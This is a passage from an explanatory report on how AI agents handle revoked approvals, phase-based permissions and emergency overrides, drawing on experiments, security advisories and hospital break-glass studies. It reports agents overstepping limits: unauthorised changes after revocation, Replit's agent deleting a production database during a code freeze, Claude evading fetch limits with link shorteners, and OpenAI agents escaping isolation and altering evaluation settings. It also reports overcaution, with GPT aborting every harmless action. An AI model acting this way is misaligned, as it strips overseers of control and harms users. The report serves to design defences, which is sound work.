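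The models could ignore the notice, so its effect also reflects their behaviour. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions, it sent the change together with the preparation request, before any notice could arrive, so its result looks worse than it is. Santos-Grueiro therefore compared pairs of runs in which the agent had behaved identically up to the change and received the notice before writing anything. Unauthorised completions fell for all five models, from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22 pairs and from 29 to 0 in Sonnet's 34.

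The status tool helped GPT because GPT used it, whereas Sonnet obeyed every notice but checked its status in only a third of runs. A team therefore can't assume that a model that respects a revocation will also check for one. Choi and colleagues found a similar benefit from giving models a trusted statement of whether an action was currently allowed. With that statement, four models got 15 or 16 of 16 pairs of cases right, compared with at most 2 when they had only a summary of past events.

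Agents can still overlook a clear withdrawal. In a transcript from *HINTBench* (2026), a user confirms that an agent should cancel a meeting. In the same message, the user remembers that the meeting involves an outside partner and says not to cancel it, but the agent cancels it anyway.

Warnings can also make agents too cautious. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, models saw whether their authority was still valid and had to commit or abort, with no chance to check again. GPT committed only 4 of 215 actions marked as invalid, but it also aborted all 54 harmless actions, citing a need to check again. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 invalid actions.

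### What happens after a refusal

In a second set of runs on the 18 tasks, the service checked the agent's authority in the same step as the change. No unauthorised change went through, but this was guaranteed because the service and the scoring program applied the same rule. The service also allowed every legitimate change in the runs where authority stayed the same.

In 42 of each model's 108 runs with a change, the agent had an authorised way to continue, such as renewing an out-of-date condition. In the other 66, no replacement authority existed and the agent had to stop. Of the 42 runs that allowed recovery, GPT recovered in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable recovered in all of those that it answered. Sonnet recovered in only 38%, so a refusal may end a long job that the agent could have finished.

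A badly chosen policy can cause needless refusals. In nine cases where something unrelated had changed, the service refused every request when it used one counter for all its records, but allowed every request when it checked only the facts relevant to the action. Grouped actions caused another problem in a test with LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. All five models sent two changes to a ticket in one message, both approved at version 7. The first change raised the version to 8, so the service refused the second.

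The study used synthetic tasks and ran each one only once in each arrangement, so it can't give a general failure rate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* still lists benchmarks with changing permissions as an open challenge.

### Releases that lose their approval

Another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments closely resembles the ten-hour release on a smaller scale. Agents running on OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, fixed two real bugs from the history of Requests, a Python library. They edited, tested and committed the code, then published it to a repository outside their sandbox. Publishing to *production*, the live version, and to *staging*, a trial version, required separate approvals. The instructions named a command for checking approvals and told the agent to use staging if it lost approval for production.

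GPT, Fable and Sonnet made four runs each under every condition:

| Condition | Outcome of 12 runs |
|---|---|
| Approval stays valid, and the service checks it | 12 published to production |
| Approval revoked without notice, and the service checks it | 11 published to staging, 1 stopped |
| Approval revoked with notice, and the service checks it | 12 published to staging |
| Approval revoked without notice, and the service doesn't check it | 12 published to production without authority |

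The service's design ensured that it blocked every production release whose approval had been revoked when it checked the approval, and none when it didn't. The agents moved to staging themselves, but they had been instructed to, so the result doesn't show what they would do without a named alternative. In the second condition, none of the agents ran the approval command before first trying to publish.

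Every version that these three models published passed its tests, including the 12 unauthorised ones. A guard that checked only the test result would have allowed them all. Qwen and Gemma published something in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they ran into errors or reached the limit on requests, so their results are weak evidence of how they respond to a revocation.

### Scores that credit unauthorised changes

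A benchmark can count an unauthorised change as a success. Santos-Grueiro took three retail tasks from tau-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations, and added an approval that the account owner could revoke. When the revocation came immediately before the agent's first change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made the unauthorised change in all three runs, and Qwen did so in one. The official scoring program gave all 13 of these runs full credit. With a check at the commit point, no revoked change went through. Every agent that received a notice of the revocation withheld the change, but Qwen never checked the status and so never received the notice.

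The agents couldn't have known about the last-moment revocation. The scoring program couldn't have detected it either, because it compares only the final retail database, and the approval was stored elsewhere. The experiment shows that such a revocation can go undetected, but it doesn't measure how often that matters.

Studies of agents whose authority doesn't change give some idea of how often agents exceed it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, or 4.1% when tasks with ambiguous requests were excluded. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found violations in 27% to 78% of reported tau-bench successes, but they also counted failures such as giving a customer false information.

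More reasoning may not stop agents from exceeding their authority. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that agents did so in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort.

### When a phase ends

A phase change also withdraws permissions from an agent that is already at work. If the release goes back from publishing to editing, the agent may still be preparing an upload that was allowed a minute earlier. The monitor should use the next tool result to tell the agent that it can no longer publish and what it may do instead. Waiting for the agent to ask would have worked with GPT but not reliably with the other four models.

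A single notice may be lost during a ten-hour job, because agent software often compresses earlier parts of the conversation to save space. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes runs in which an agent broke an instruction only after the information about it had disappeared from the agent's context. A safer design includes the current phase of work in every tool result.

The service that makes the change must still check the phase when it commits the change, because the phase can end after the agent has read its last message. In the release, the registry relies on a 30-second confirmation from the workflow service for this check. The confirmation can remain valid for up to 30 seconds plus twice the clock error after the phase ends. The agent obtains it just before uploading, so the team could probably make it expire after a few seconds.

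Ending a phase must also stop actions that the agent has already sent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six agent frameworks did not reliably prevent actions from taking effect, and that an external gate fixed this in the tests. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that cancelling a task, revoking its token or closing its program can each leave a queued message or reservation that still takes effect. In the paper's small test, late actions went through in all three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew its authority at the source. The service rejected them in all four runs where it had its own block. If the release agent queues its upload at 17:42 and the publishing phase ends at 17:43, the service must therefore check the phase again when the upload leaves the queue.

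## Records from deployed agents

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on several of its owner's machines, had a security flaw before version 2026.3.22. If the operator tightened the policy while an action was queued, the action could still run even if the new policy forbade it. OpenClaw now checks the current policy when it delivers a queued action. The target machine carries out the action a little later, so the check comes shortly before the commit point.

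### Approvals that covered the wrong thing

This flaw is one of 17 that Santos-Grueiro collected from security advisories, public notices that describe a flaw and name the version that fixes it. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, two the code editor Cursor, and two Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

In five cases, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on changed. One of these changes was the tightened policy. The other four were to the contents of an approved script, the program that an approved command's name referred to, a link to an approved folder, and the settings of an approved tool server. In the other 12 cases, nothing changed after the approval, but the product ran something the approval didn't cover.

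A Claude Code user could approve a plugin at one exact commit but get the latest code from a branch with the same name as that commit. Claude Code now compares the hash of the fetched code with the approved one. In OpenClaw, after a user chose "Allow Always" for one exact command, the agent could run the same program with different arguments. The fix was to store the arguments with the approval. Two other reusable approvals in OpenClaw also worked in a different folder or on a different machine, and the fixes tie them to the original folder or machine.

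Phase limits would probably have helped with only some of these flaws. Making each approval expire when its phase ended would have stopped the queued action only if OpenClaw had checked the phase again at delivery. The reusable approvals would have been dangerous for less time, but still too broad. The plugin flaw would have remained, because Claude Code could fetch the wrong code seconds after the user approved the right code.

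Each fix checks a single fact, usually when the action runs. In 14 cases, the commit-time rule would have required the same kind of check under any policy. The other three cases concern the script, the program and the folder link. In those, the rule would have helped only if the policy's author had listed the fact that the fix checks.

Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. An advisory had to name a fixed version, an approval or operator policy, and a lasting effect outside what that approval or policy allowed. The rules excluded mistakes in parsing commands, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran with no approval at all. Santos-Grueiro also excluded four ambiguous advisories. A language model separately applied the rules to all 21 candidates and reached the same decision on 18.

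The count can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many approvals these products handled correctly. It includes only flaws that someone found, reported and fixed. OpenClaw's 13 might reflect a weaker design, closer scrutiny or greater willingness to publish. An advisory describes what could happen, so the 17 cases don't show that anyone was harmed.

Older software has had the same problem. Santos-Grueiro cites a 2024 advisory about Jenkins, a program that automates software builds. Jenkins let users rebuild a run after someone had revoked the approval for its script.

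### Whether approvals expire

How long an approval lasts matters less if the software never looks at it again. Santos-Grueiro examined how six agent products and toolkits treated approvals in October 2026:

| Product | What happens after a person approves |
|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4 | It matches approvals to waiting calls by position, and doesn't recheck the approval when the call runs |
| LangGraph 1.2.10 | It keeps the approval, with no expiry and no way to withdraw it |
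| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | It runs every waiting action once the user confirms |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | It looks up the decision when the call runs, using the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments |
| Claude Code | It checks again where a file path leads when it opens the file |
| Codex | Its documentation doesn't specify what a one-time approval covers |

An expiry time on an approval would have no effect in LangChain or OpenHands unless the team added a check at execution. OpenAI's toolkit would detect whether the arguments had changed since the approval, but the facts behind the approval may no longer be true even if the arguments match.

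In a test of LangChain with five models, Santos-Grueiro changed the facts behind an approval after the agent had requested an action. In the 23 runs that reached this point, LangChain carried out all 28 changes without authority. The model couldn't have prevented this, because it had no turn between the change and the action.

Santos-Grueiro then ran the same cases with an added check, which took 187 lines of code. The check refused all 28, which follows from its design, but the design does not determine how agents respond to a refusal. In the 20 runs with the four models that Santos-Grueiro accessed over the internet, every agent reread the records before trying again. Those agents then made 19 authorised changes and no unauthorised ones.

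### What enforces a planning mode

A planning mode divides a coding task into two phases. The agent first reads the code and proposes a plan, then makes the changes. The separation is firm only if the software itself blocks edits in the first phase, rather than relying on an instruction to the model.

One way to build such a separation is to define a planning agent that has no editing tools and a second agent that does. Madatha compared how coding products enforced the tool limits in these definitions in June 2026:

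| Product | Enforcement while the agent runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | It rejects tools outside the list it read at the start of the session, and can run a team's own checks before each write or shell command |
| Cursor | It limits access indirectly, through rules for particular files and the settings of tool servers, and can run a check before each shell command |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | None from the configuration file |
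| Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro | Little or none from the agent's definition |

The same definition can therefore be a firm limit in one product and only a statement of intent in another. The comparison doesn't cover other kinds of protection, such as Codex's sandbox. Madatha warns that these products' formats change quickly.

Claude Code's list is fixed for the session, so the list alone can't add or remove tools when the phase changes. The checks before each call are better suited because they can look up the current phase every time. A team could have them refuse every write until the user accepts the plan. As with Rel(AI)Build's gates, this works only if the agent can't edit the checks or the record of the phase.

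User acceptance is a good guard for this transition because a person can judge the plan before any of it takes effect. However, acceptance permits editing in general, so the agent may make changes the plan didn't mention. Any action that would be hard to undo still needs its own check.

### Few projects declare any limits

Most projects don't appear to use even the fixed limits that these products offer. Madatha surveyed 10,008 public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The survey covered coding agents' configuration files and workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds, tests and releases software.

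| Kind of file | Files examined | Files that declare permission limits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent configuration | 6,145 | 31 | 0.5% |
| GitHub Actions workflow | 24,436 | 8,158 | 33.4% |

Madatha calls the program that searched for these declarations fragile, because agent configurations have no standard way to write permissions. Six of its 37 matches in the agent files were wrong, and it may have missed other declarations. But to match the 33% rate, the agent files would need about 2,050 declarations, and the program would have to have missed more than 98% of them. The difference is therefore probably real, although the exact figure for agents is unreliable.

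Madatha's comparison of workflow files with agent files may exaggerate how careless people are with agents. Workflow files have a standard place for permissions, whereas many agent files are mainly instructions in ordinary language. Some users may also set limits in private settings that a public repository doesn't contain. Madatha chose repositories because they had these kinds of files, so the sample doesn't represent GitHub as a whole. Only 846 of the repositories had an agent configuration.

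Agent files are also newer than workflows, with a median age of 4 months compared with 17, and their owners seldom revise them. About 58% of agent files had only one commit. Adjusting for age narrows the gap, to a median of 0.4 commits a month for agent files and 0.6 for workflows. About 10% of all files of both kinds were exact copies of a file in another repository, after adjusting for *forks* (copies of whole projects). A team that copies another project's file and never revises it is unlikely to have limits that fit its own work, let alone each phase of it.

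Configuration files in 318 repositories (3.2%) contained text that looked like a credential. Madatha didn't check these matches by hand. Any real credentials among them would be standing permissions, because anyone who read the file could use them for as long as they worked.

The survey couldn't measure whether permissions changed as work progressed, because a configuration file doesn't record what happens during a task. Even the 31 agent files that declared limits may have given their agents the same permissions from start to finish.

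### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, an online service for building software, deleted live data at a time when its user had forbidden changes. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, posted on 18 July that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software.

Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. SFist (2025) reproduces both posts, so the main facts don't depend on the agent's account. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That is poor evidence of the cause, since a model can produce a plausible but inaccurate explanation of its behaviour.

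The freeze was evidently an instruction that the agent could break. Masad acknowledged users' complaints about code freezes and said Replit was working on a mode for planning and chat only. According to Fortune (2025), this mode is meant to let users work with the agent without risking live code. Replit had also started to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

The deletion would very probably have failed if the freeze had been a phase without write permission, enforced by a monitor in front of the database. This assumes that the monitor covered database commands as well as file edits. A planning mode that blocked only code changes might have left the database exposed. The phase would have been easy to identify, because the user had declared the freeze and the agent needed no way to end it.

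Separating the databases would probably have prevented the deletion too, and it works even when no freeze is in force. It lowers the agent's maximum permissions, since an agent doing development work cannot reach production data at all. Some part of the system still has to change the production database when a new version goes live, and phase limits would be useful there.

The lasting damage is less clear. Masad said that Replit kept backups and that users could restore a project with one click. NDTV reported that he also promised a review of what had gone wrong. The Stack was sceptical of the affair and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent's statement that it couldn't reverse the change.

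### Amazon's Kiro outage

Accounts of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) differ on whether an AI agent was to blame. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the incident, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and that the agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment.

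Amazon disputes this explanation and attributes the outage to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual change. It also says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. Amazon calls the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI tools "entirely false".

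The two accounts differ more on blame than on permissions. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say which tool made the change or directly deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Both accounts are consistent with a role that allowed too much. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a second-hand summary of the newspaper's report, adds that Kiro had its operator's permissions and that its changes normally needed two people's approval.

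Amazon hasn't published enough facts to establish whether a phase limit would have prevented the outage. If Kiro was still diagnosing a fault, a read-only phase would have stopped the deletion. If it had reached a phase for changing the live system, it would have had permission to make changes, and the limit would have helped only if deleting an environment required separate permission. Whoever misconfigured the role could have made the same mistake in the permissions for that phase.

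Amazon's remedies include mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon didn't specify in its statement whether a colleague reviews each request or approves a role once, after which the role stays in use. An agent can't satisfy a review of each request by itself, but a role reviewed only once is still a standing permission.

### Live internet access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out with live internet access. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things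 and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. The model sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved killing.

Separating the test into a phase for inventing tasks and one for performing them probably wouldn't have prevented this, because submitting the form was part of performing a task and the second phase might well have allowed it. A permission ceiling that ruled out submissions to real sites would have been more useful, as would giving the model copies of the pages to practise on.

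Anthropic later turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those that had caused no trouble, until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Restoring this standing permission therefore depended on the monitoring and not on a model's promise to behave.

The report also describes cases where Claude used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A phase limit enforced only by that tool could have failed in the same way. To prevent this, the monitor has to check both the address the agent supplies and the page it finally leads to.

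OpenAI reported that in the July 2026 incident its agents also got past the controls meant to isolate them and reached the company's research infrastructure. Some of the agents changed evaluation settings there, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). The incident gives little reason to think phase limits would have helped, because the agents were already acting outside their permissions.

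## Emergency override in hospitals and computing operations

Suppose that at 19:00, an hour after the ten-hour release ended, users report that version 2.4.1 deletes their files. The agent still reads incoming bug reports, but its publishing permission has expired, so it can't withdraw the version, and more people install it every minute.

Any narrow set of permissions will eventually block something necessary, because the people who write it can't foresee every situation. In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (2010), Peisert and Bishop compare too little access to a denial of service against people trying to do their jobs. Break-glass access, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm, lets those people override the restriction. Hospitals rely on it heavily. In the thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Røstad explains that care is often unpredictable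 and hard to fit into strict rules, and that in a crisis the availability of information matters more than privacy.

An emergency override grants access that ordinary permissions deny, so staff who find those permissions too narrow can use it every day. The narrow permissions then restrict little in practice.

### Models of emergency access

Povey (1999) writes in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems rarely consider the risk of refusing access. In his example, a user with a deadline arrives early and finds that someone has changed the printer's configuration. The administrator is away, and the user has no right to edit the configuration file. Povey would call editing the file anyway *questionable*, meaning that it goes beyond the user's normal rights but may be justified. He calls actions *legitimate* if the rules explicitly allow them and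 *dangerous* if the rules explicitly forbid them.

Povey's *optimistic* access control lets questionable actions go ahead and leaves an administrator to judge them afterwards. The system runs only operations that have a certified *compensating* operation, which can return the data to a valid state. It also records everything needed for the reversal in a log that nobody can rewrite. Povey's prototype for the Solaris operating system could reverse changes to files.

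This approach assumes that users are generally trustworthy, that they seldom need to take questionable actions, and that an administrator can repair any damage. Povey thought the risk of fraud made it unsuitable for accounting, but suggested that it might suit health care, where work is urgent and collaborative. That may be right for changes to a patient's record, but if a colleague reads a diagnosis out of curiosity, no compensating operation can undo the disclosure.

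Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009), in *How to securely break into RBAC*, added emergency access to role-based access control. An ordinary system either grants or denies a request. Theirs has a third answer, which means that the user has no access but may break the glass. Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, describes the steps:

1. A doctor asks to open a restricted report.
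2. The system finds that the doctor's role doesn't allow this, but does allow breaking the glass.
3. It warns the doctor and asks for a reason.
4. If the doctor goes ahead, the system marks the glass as broken and carries out any attached duties, such as emailing a manager.
5. The doctor's original request now succeeds.
6. The glass resets after a set event, such as 30 minutes or three accesses, or when an authorised person resets it.

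The policy's author decides how much access each break-glass override gives. An override might let one role perform one operation on one record for half an hour, or it might open everything in that record for a day. In the second case, once one doctor has used the override, everyone else with the right to use it can open the record without seeing a warning.

Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, replaced the single override with graded *emergency levels*. Each level is a policy that allows everything the regular policy allows, and something more:

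actions allowed by the regular policy ⊂ actions allowed by the emergency level

A separate policy determines who may switch each emergency level on and off. The system checks each request against the regular policy first, then against the active emergency levels, starting with those closest to the regular policy. It applies the duties attached to the first policy that allows the request, so a minor exception needn't trigger the alarms meant for a major one. In one example, only a medical record's owner can normally change or delete it, and an emergency permission lets every user read it. If two levels are equally close to the regular policy, the result can depend on how the software sorts them, so designers should avoid giving such levels different duties.

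For agents, the most useful part of this model is its separate policy on activation, which lets one party switch on an emergency permission and another use it.

### How often hospital staff override the limits

All three models depend on someone reviewing the overrides. Røstad and Edsberg, in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital's patient-record system. They found that staff used overrides too often and too widely to count as exceptions, and that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible. Røstad's thesis later concluded that permissions should follow the process of care, much as phase limits follow the stages of a task. On this view, frequent overrides suggest that the ordinary permissions are wrong.

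Norway's national audit office, Riksrevisjonen, found similar weaknesses at four hospital trusts in 2014. According to its report *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, staff who wanted to open a record outside their normal access had to give a reason, but the software accepted any word or even a single character. The software's preset reasons also fitted their work poorly.

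Reviews of access to patient records were rare. Oslo University Hospital reported more than 100 million look-ups a year, and checked mainly the records of prominent people and of patients who suspected snooping. The University Hospital of North Norway checked its logs 45 times in three years, and St. Olavs Hospital estimated that it did about ten checks a year. All four trusts said their methods were unsuited to detecting snooping. Bergen's trust did review its emergency-access log every month, which may have been manageable because it usually gave emergency access only to doctors.

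Riksrevisjonen also found that the emergency override at the University Hospital of North Norway exposed records too widely. When one employee gave a reason and opened a record, it became available for 24 hours to other staff, including those with no part in the patient's treatment.

A hospital in Porto provides figures on what a warning can do. A Portuguese law of 2005 restricted access to genetic information, and the hospital authorised a group of 11 doctors to read reports that contained it. From May 2009, any other doctor who tried to open one saw a warning and had to give a reason to continue. The hospital's clinical board received a weekly list of those who did. Ferreira compared the first eight months with the same months a year earlier:

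| Measure | Before the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports on file at the end | 1,909 | 3,979 |
| Attempts by doctors outside the group, per 100 reports | 25 | 25 |
| Attempts that succeeded, per 100 reports | 25 | 14 |
| Attempts abandoned at the warning, per 100 reports | None | 11 |

The doctors abandoned 448 of their 1,010 attempts, or 44%. Ferreira takes this as evidence that the warning filters out unauthorised access, and it probably did stop some. But the system didn't show which reports contained genetic information until a doctor tried to open one, so some doctors may have reached the warning by accident. Others may have needed the report and given up, since 404 of the 448 abandoned attempts ended with the doctor closing the browser. Successful accesses from outside the group still rose, from about 480 to 562, because the number of reports had doubled.

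The reasons doctors gave for those 562 overrides suggest that many weren't emergencies. Doctors chose the ready-made reason that the information was urgent in 41% of cases, and "I should belong to the group" in another 26%. They wrote their own reasons in the other 184 cases, saying in 44 that they were the patient's own doctor, in 30 that they had ordered the test, and in 19 that they already belonged to the authorised group. The list of authorised doctors was evidently too short or out of date. Ferreira doesn't report how many overrides the clinical board found unjustified.

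Australia's national My Health Record system lets patients restrict access with a code, which health workers can override in an emergency. The national audit office (ANAO) found in 2019 that the agency running the system couldn't be sure every override had respected privacy. Citing the audit, Government News reported 205 overrides in March 2019, up from 80 in July 2018, and said only 8.2% were intended uses of the function. The agency had not notified the privacy regulator of any of the overrides.

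The 8.2% figure is the share of overrides, about 17 of the 205, that involved records with access controls. The other 188 or so involved records with no restriction to override. Some of those users may have been snooping, but others may have misunderstood the function. Either way, reviewers can learn very little from an alarm that usually goes off when there is nothing to override.

The regulator later surveyed 150 clinics and 150 pharmacies whose staff had used the override in 2022, according to the system's logs. OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access*, published in 2024, found that 65% of those who responded were apparently unaware that the override had been used. Only 28% said they made a record each time, and fewer than 13% reviewed access logs. Even among the 89 organisations with a policy on keeping records of overrides, almost half kept none.

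Over 63% of respondents chose no reason that matched the legal definition of an emergency. This probably includes the 31% who said their organisation didn't use the function. Some respondents used it when the patient had consented, and some to look at their own records. Just 5% gave only unauthorised reasons, and only 16 organisations had ever identified possible misuse. These low numbers aren't very reassuring, because organisations that don't check their logs are unlikely to find misuse. None of these hospital and health-record studies reports what share of overrides turned out to be unjustified after a full review.

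Requiring break-glass access too widely makes the problem worse because, as with permission prompts, people who see the same warning all day have less reason to read it. Henry (2025), in *Myth or fact?*, reports that some American health organisations require break-glass access for all patients. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?*, advises against applying it to the records of every employee who is also a patient, and recommends it only for employees who ask for it.

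### Emergency accounts in computing

Computing teams have traditionally kept powerful emergency accounts ready. Brucker and Petritsch describe four steps: create the accounts, distribute them, monitor their use, and clean up afterwards. The account details might be on a smart card, or on a printed page in a glass cabinet. Cleaning up should include replacing the password, since anyone who has read the page could use it again.

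An account of this kind is a standing permission, even if nobody uses it for years. *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper from the company AlienGiraffe AI (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), recommends an account that can only request temporary access.

| Feature | Account prepared in advance | Account that can only make requests |
|---|---|---|
| Power before an emergency | Full emergency access | None |
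| Who opens it | Whoever has the password or card | Several approvers |
| Alert | When someone uses the account, if the team has set one up | Immediately on activation |
| How access ends | Someone cleans up | Automatically, after a short time |
| Main weakness | A thief gets full access | The approvers or the approval system may be unavailable |

Bistolfi and colleagues report no tests of their design. They cite a breach at Microsoft in support, which they attribute to an account with the same kind of elevated access. But they also say this was an old test account that had accumulated permissions, so the breach is better evidence against standing permissions in general than against emergency accounts.

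Requiring several approvers protects against one careless or dishonest person, but it can cause delays. Suppose a team has five maintainers and each has an independent 70% chance of answering within ten minutes. The chance that at least two answer is 97%. If each has only a 30% chance at night, the chance that at least two answer falls to 47%, but the chance that at least one answers is still 83%. A sensible policy might require one approver for an action that is easy to undo and two for anything more serious.

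The approval system could also fail in the same outage that creates the emergency, so a team may want to keep one sealed account that works without that system. Only people should be able to reach the account, because an agent that could read the password would have a standing permission to do everything.

### Where agents differ from clinicians

Ferreira expects users who know about the audit to access only what they can justify. A doctor who breaks the glass without good reason may have to explain it to the clinical board and could face discipline. An agent's owner can shut it down, retrain it or, as in AgentCap, lower its trust score, but there is little reason to assume that this prospect would restrain the agent during a task.

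A warning may still have some effect. In an experiment by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B used powerful tools less often when told to prefer the least privilege, but it still used them too often for such an instruction to be the only safeguard on an emergency permission.

A stated reason is also weaker evidence when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a person. A tired nurse might type only a full stop in the reason field, which at least looks suspicious, but an agent can write a fluent, specific justification for almost any request. If a planted instruction has misled the agent, the justification may match its actual reasoning and still be wrong. The system should therefore treat the reason as a claim to check.

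Agents also work much faster than doctors. In Porto, 135 doctors made 562 overrides in eight months. An agent making one call every two seconds could make as many in 19 minutes, before a weekly email reached anyone. Limits on the number and type of actions must therefore apply before the agent acts, with later review as a second safeguard.

### What it costs to wait

Despite these differences, giving agents no override can also cause harm while they wait for a person. Suppose 40 people install the faulty package every minute, and a maintainer usually takes 30 minutes to answer an alert. An emergency system that could hide the version after five minutes would prevent 25 × 40 = 1,000 faulty installations.

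If the alarm were false, 1,000 people would get the previous version instead, with the old bug that the release was meant to fix. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is genuine, *S* the harm that quick action prevents if it is, and *C* the harm that the action causes if it isn't. Opening the override does more good than harm on average when

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*S* + *C*)

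If the team considers deleted files 20 times as bad as the old bug, *S* is 20,000 and *C* is 1,000. The override is then worth opening if the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds about 5%. If the only available action were to delete the version permanently, which would break every project that depended on it, and the team put *C* at 100,000, the chance would have to exceed 83%.

The main argument for restricting an agent's override to reversible actions is that a wrong decision then does little harm, so the agent can act on weak evidence when nobody is awake to check it.

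An official emergency route may also keep an agent from trying something worse, such as searching for other access tokens, as the Claude Code agent did. A monitor that returned "denied, but you may request an emergency withdrawal" would at least give such an agent a permitted option.

### A rollback policy for the release

The release job's ceiling doesn't include withdrawing a version, so the team has to issue a second grant beforehand, for emergencies only. Suppose the registry can hide a version from new installations and restore it later. The policy might be:

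| Part of the policy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | Hide the newest version of this one package |
| Request | The release agent names the version and links to the users' reports |
| Alert | A separate emergency service contacts every maintainer at once |
| Opening | Any maintainer may approve or refuse; if nobody answers within five minutes, the service opens the override if three established users have reported lost files |
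| Permission | One use, for version 2.4.1 only |
| Closing | After that use or after ten minutes, whichever comes first |
| Clean-up | The service replaces any credential that the agent could have seen |
| Review | A maintainer decides whether to restore the version and records whether the request was justified |

In the example, the agent makes its request at 19:02. Nobody answers, so the service checks the reports and opens the override at 19:07. The agent hides the version, which uses up the permission. At 19:32 a maintainer reads the alert, confirms the fault and leaves the version hidden. If the reports had been false, the maintainer could have restored the version.

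The permission expires on its own, but the change made under it has to stay in place until a person reviews it. If the registry automatically restored the version after ten minutes, it would start distributing the faulty package again.

Although the agent can only request the override, not open it, the team should assume a misdirected agent could get the version hidden. A stranger with three old accounts could post false reports, and the agent would pass them on as genuine. The reachable-authority procedure therefore counts hiding one version as something the agent can bring about without any maintainer's consent. The team should adopt the automatic rule only if it can accept that result. If version 2.4.1 fixes a security hole, for example, an attacker could use a false alarm to bring the hole back, so the team should require a maintainer's approval.

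Hiding a package version is reversible only in the narrow sense that the version can be restored. Hiding it doesn't recover anyone's files or remove the package from machines that already have it. For a live service, a rollback may not be reversible at all. If the new version has converted the database to a new format, the old version may be unable to read it, or may damage it by trying. Rolling back then needs a tested backup and a person's decision.

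The override doesn't cover publishing a repaired version either, because users will install it within minutes and nobody can undo those installations. The agent has to go through the editing, testing and publishing phases again, with the usual guards.

In the Norwegian and Australian hospitals, overrides kept working whether or not anyone reviewed them, so neglecting the reviews had no immediate consequence. To make review necessary, the emergency service can refuse to open automatically a second time until a maintainer has recorded a decision on the first. A second emergency on the same night would then need a maintainer, but the automatic route couldn't become routine without anyone noticing. The team should also count override requests. If the agent needs the override after every third release, the fault lies in the tests or the ordinary permissions.

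No trial has tested this policy. The closest experiments on agents, by Santos-Grueiro and by Davidovich and colleagues, concern revoked approvals and ordinary restrictions, so they don't show whether an agent would use an override only in real emergencies. To find out, researchers would have to mix genuine failures with false reports and count both the needless withdrawals and the minutes saved.
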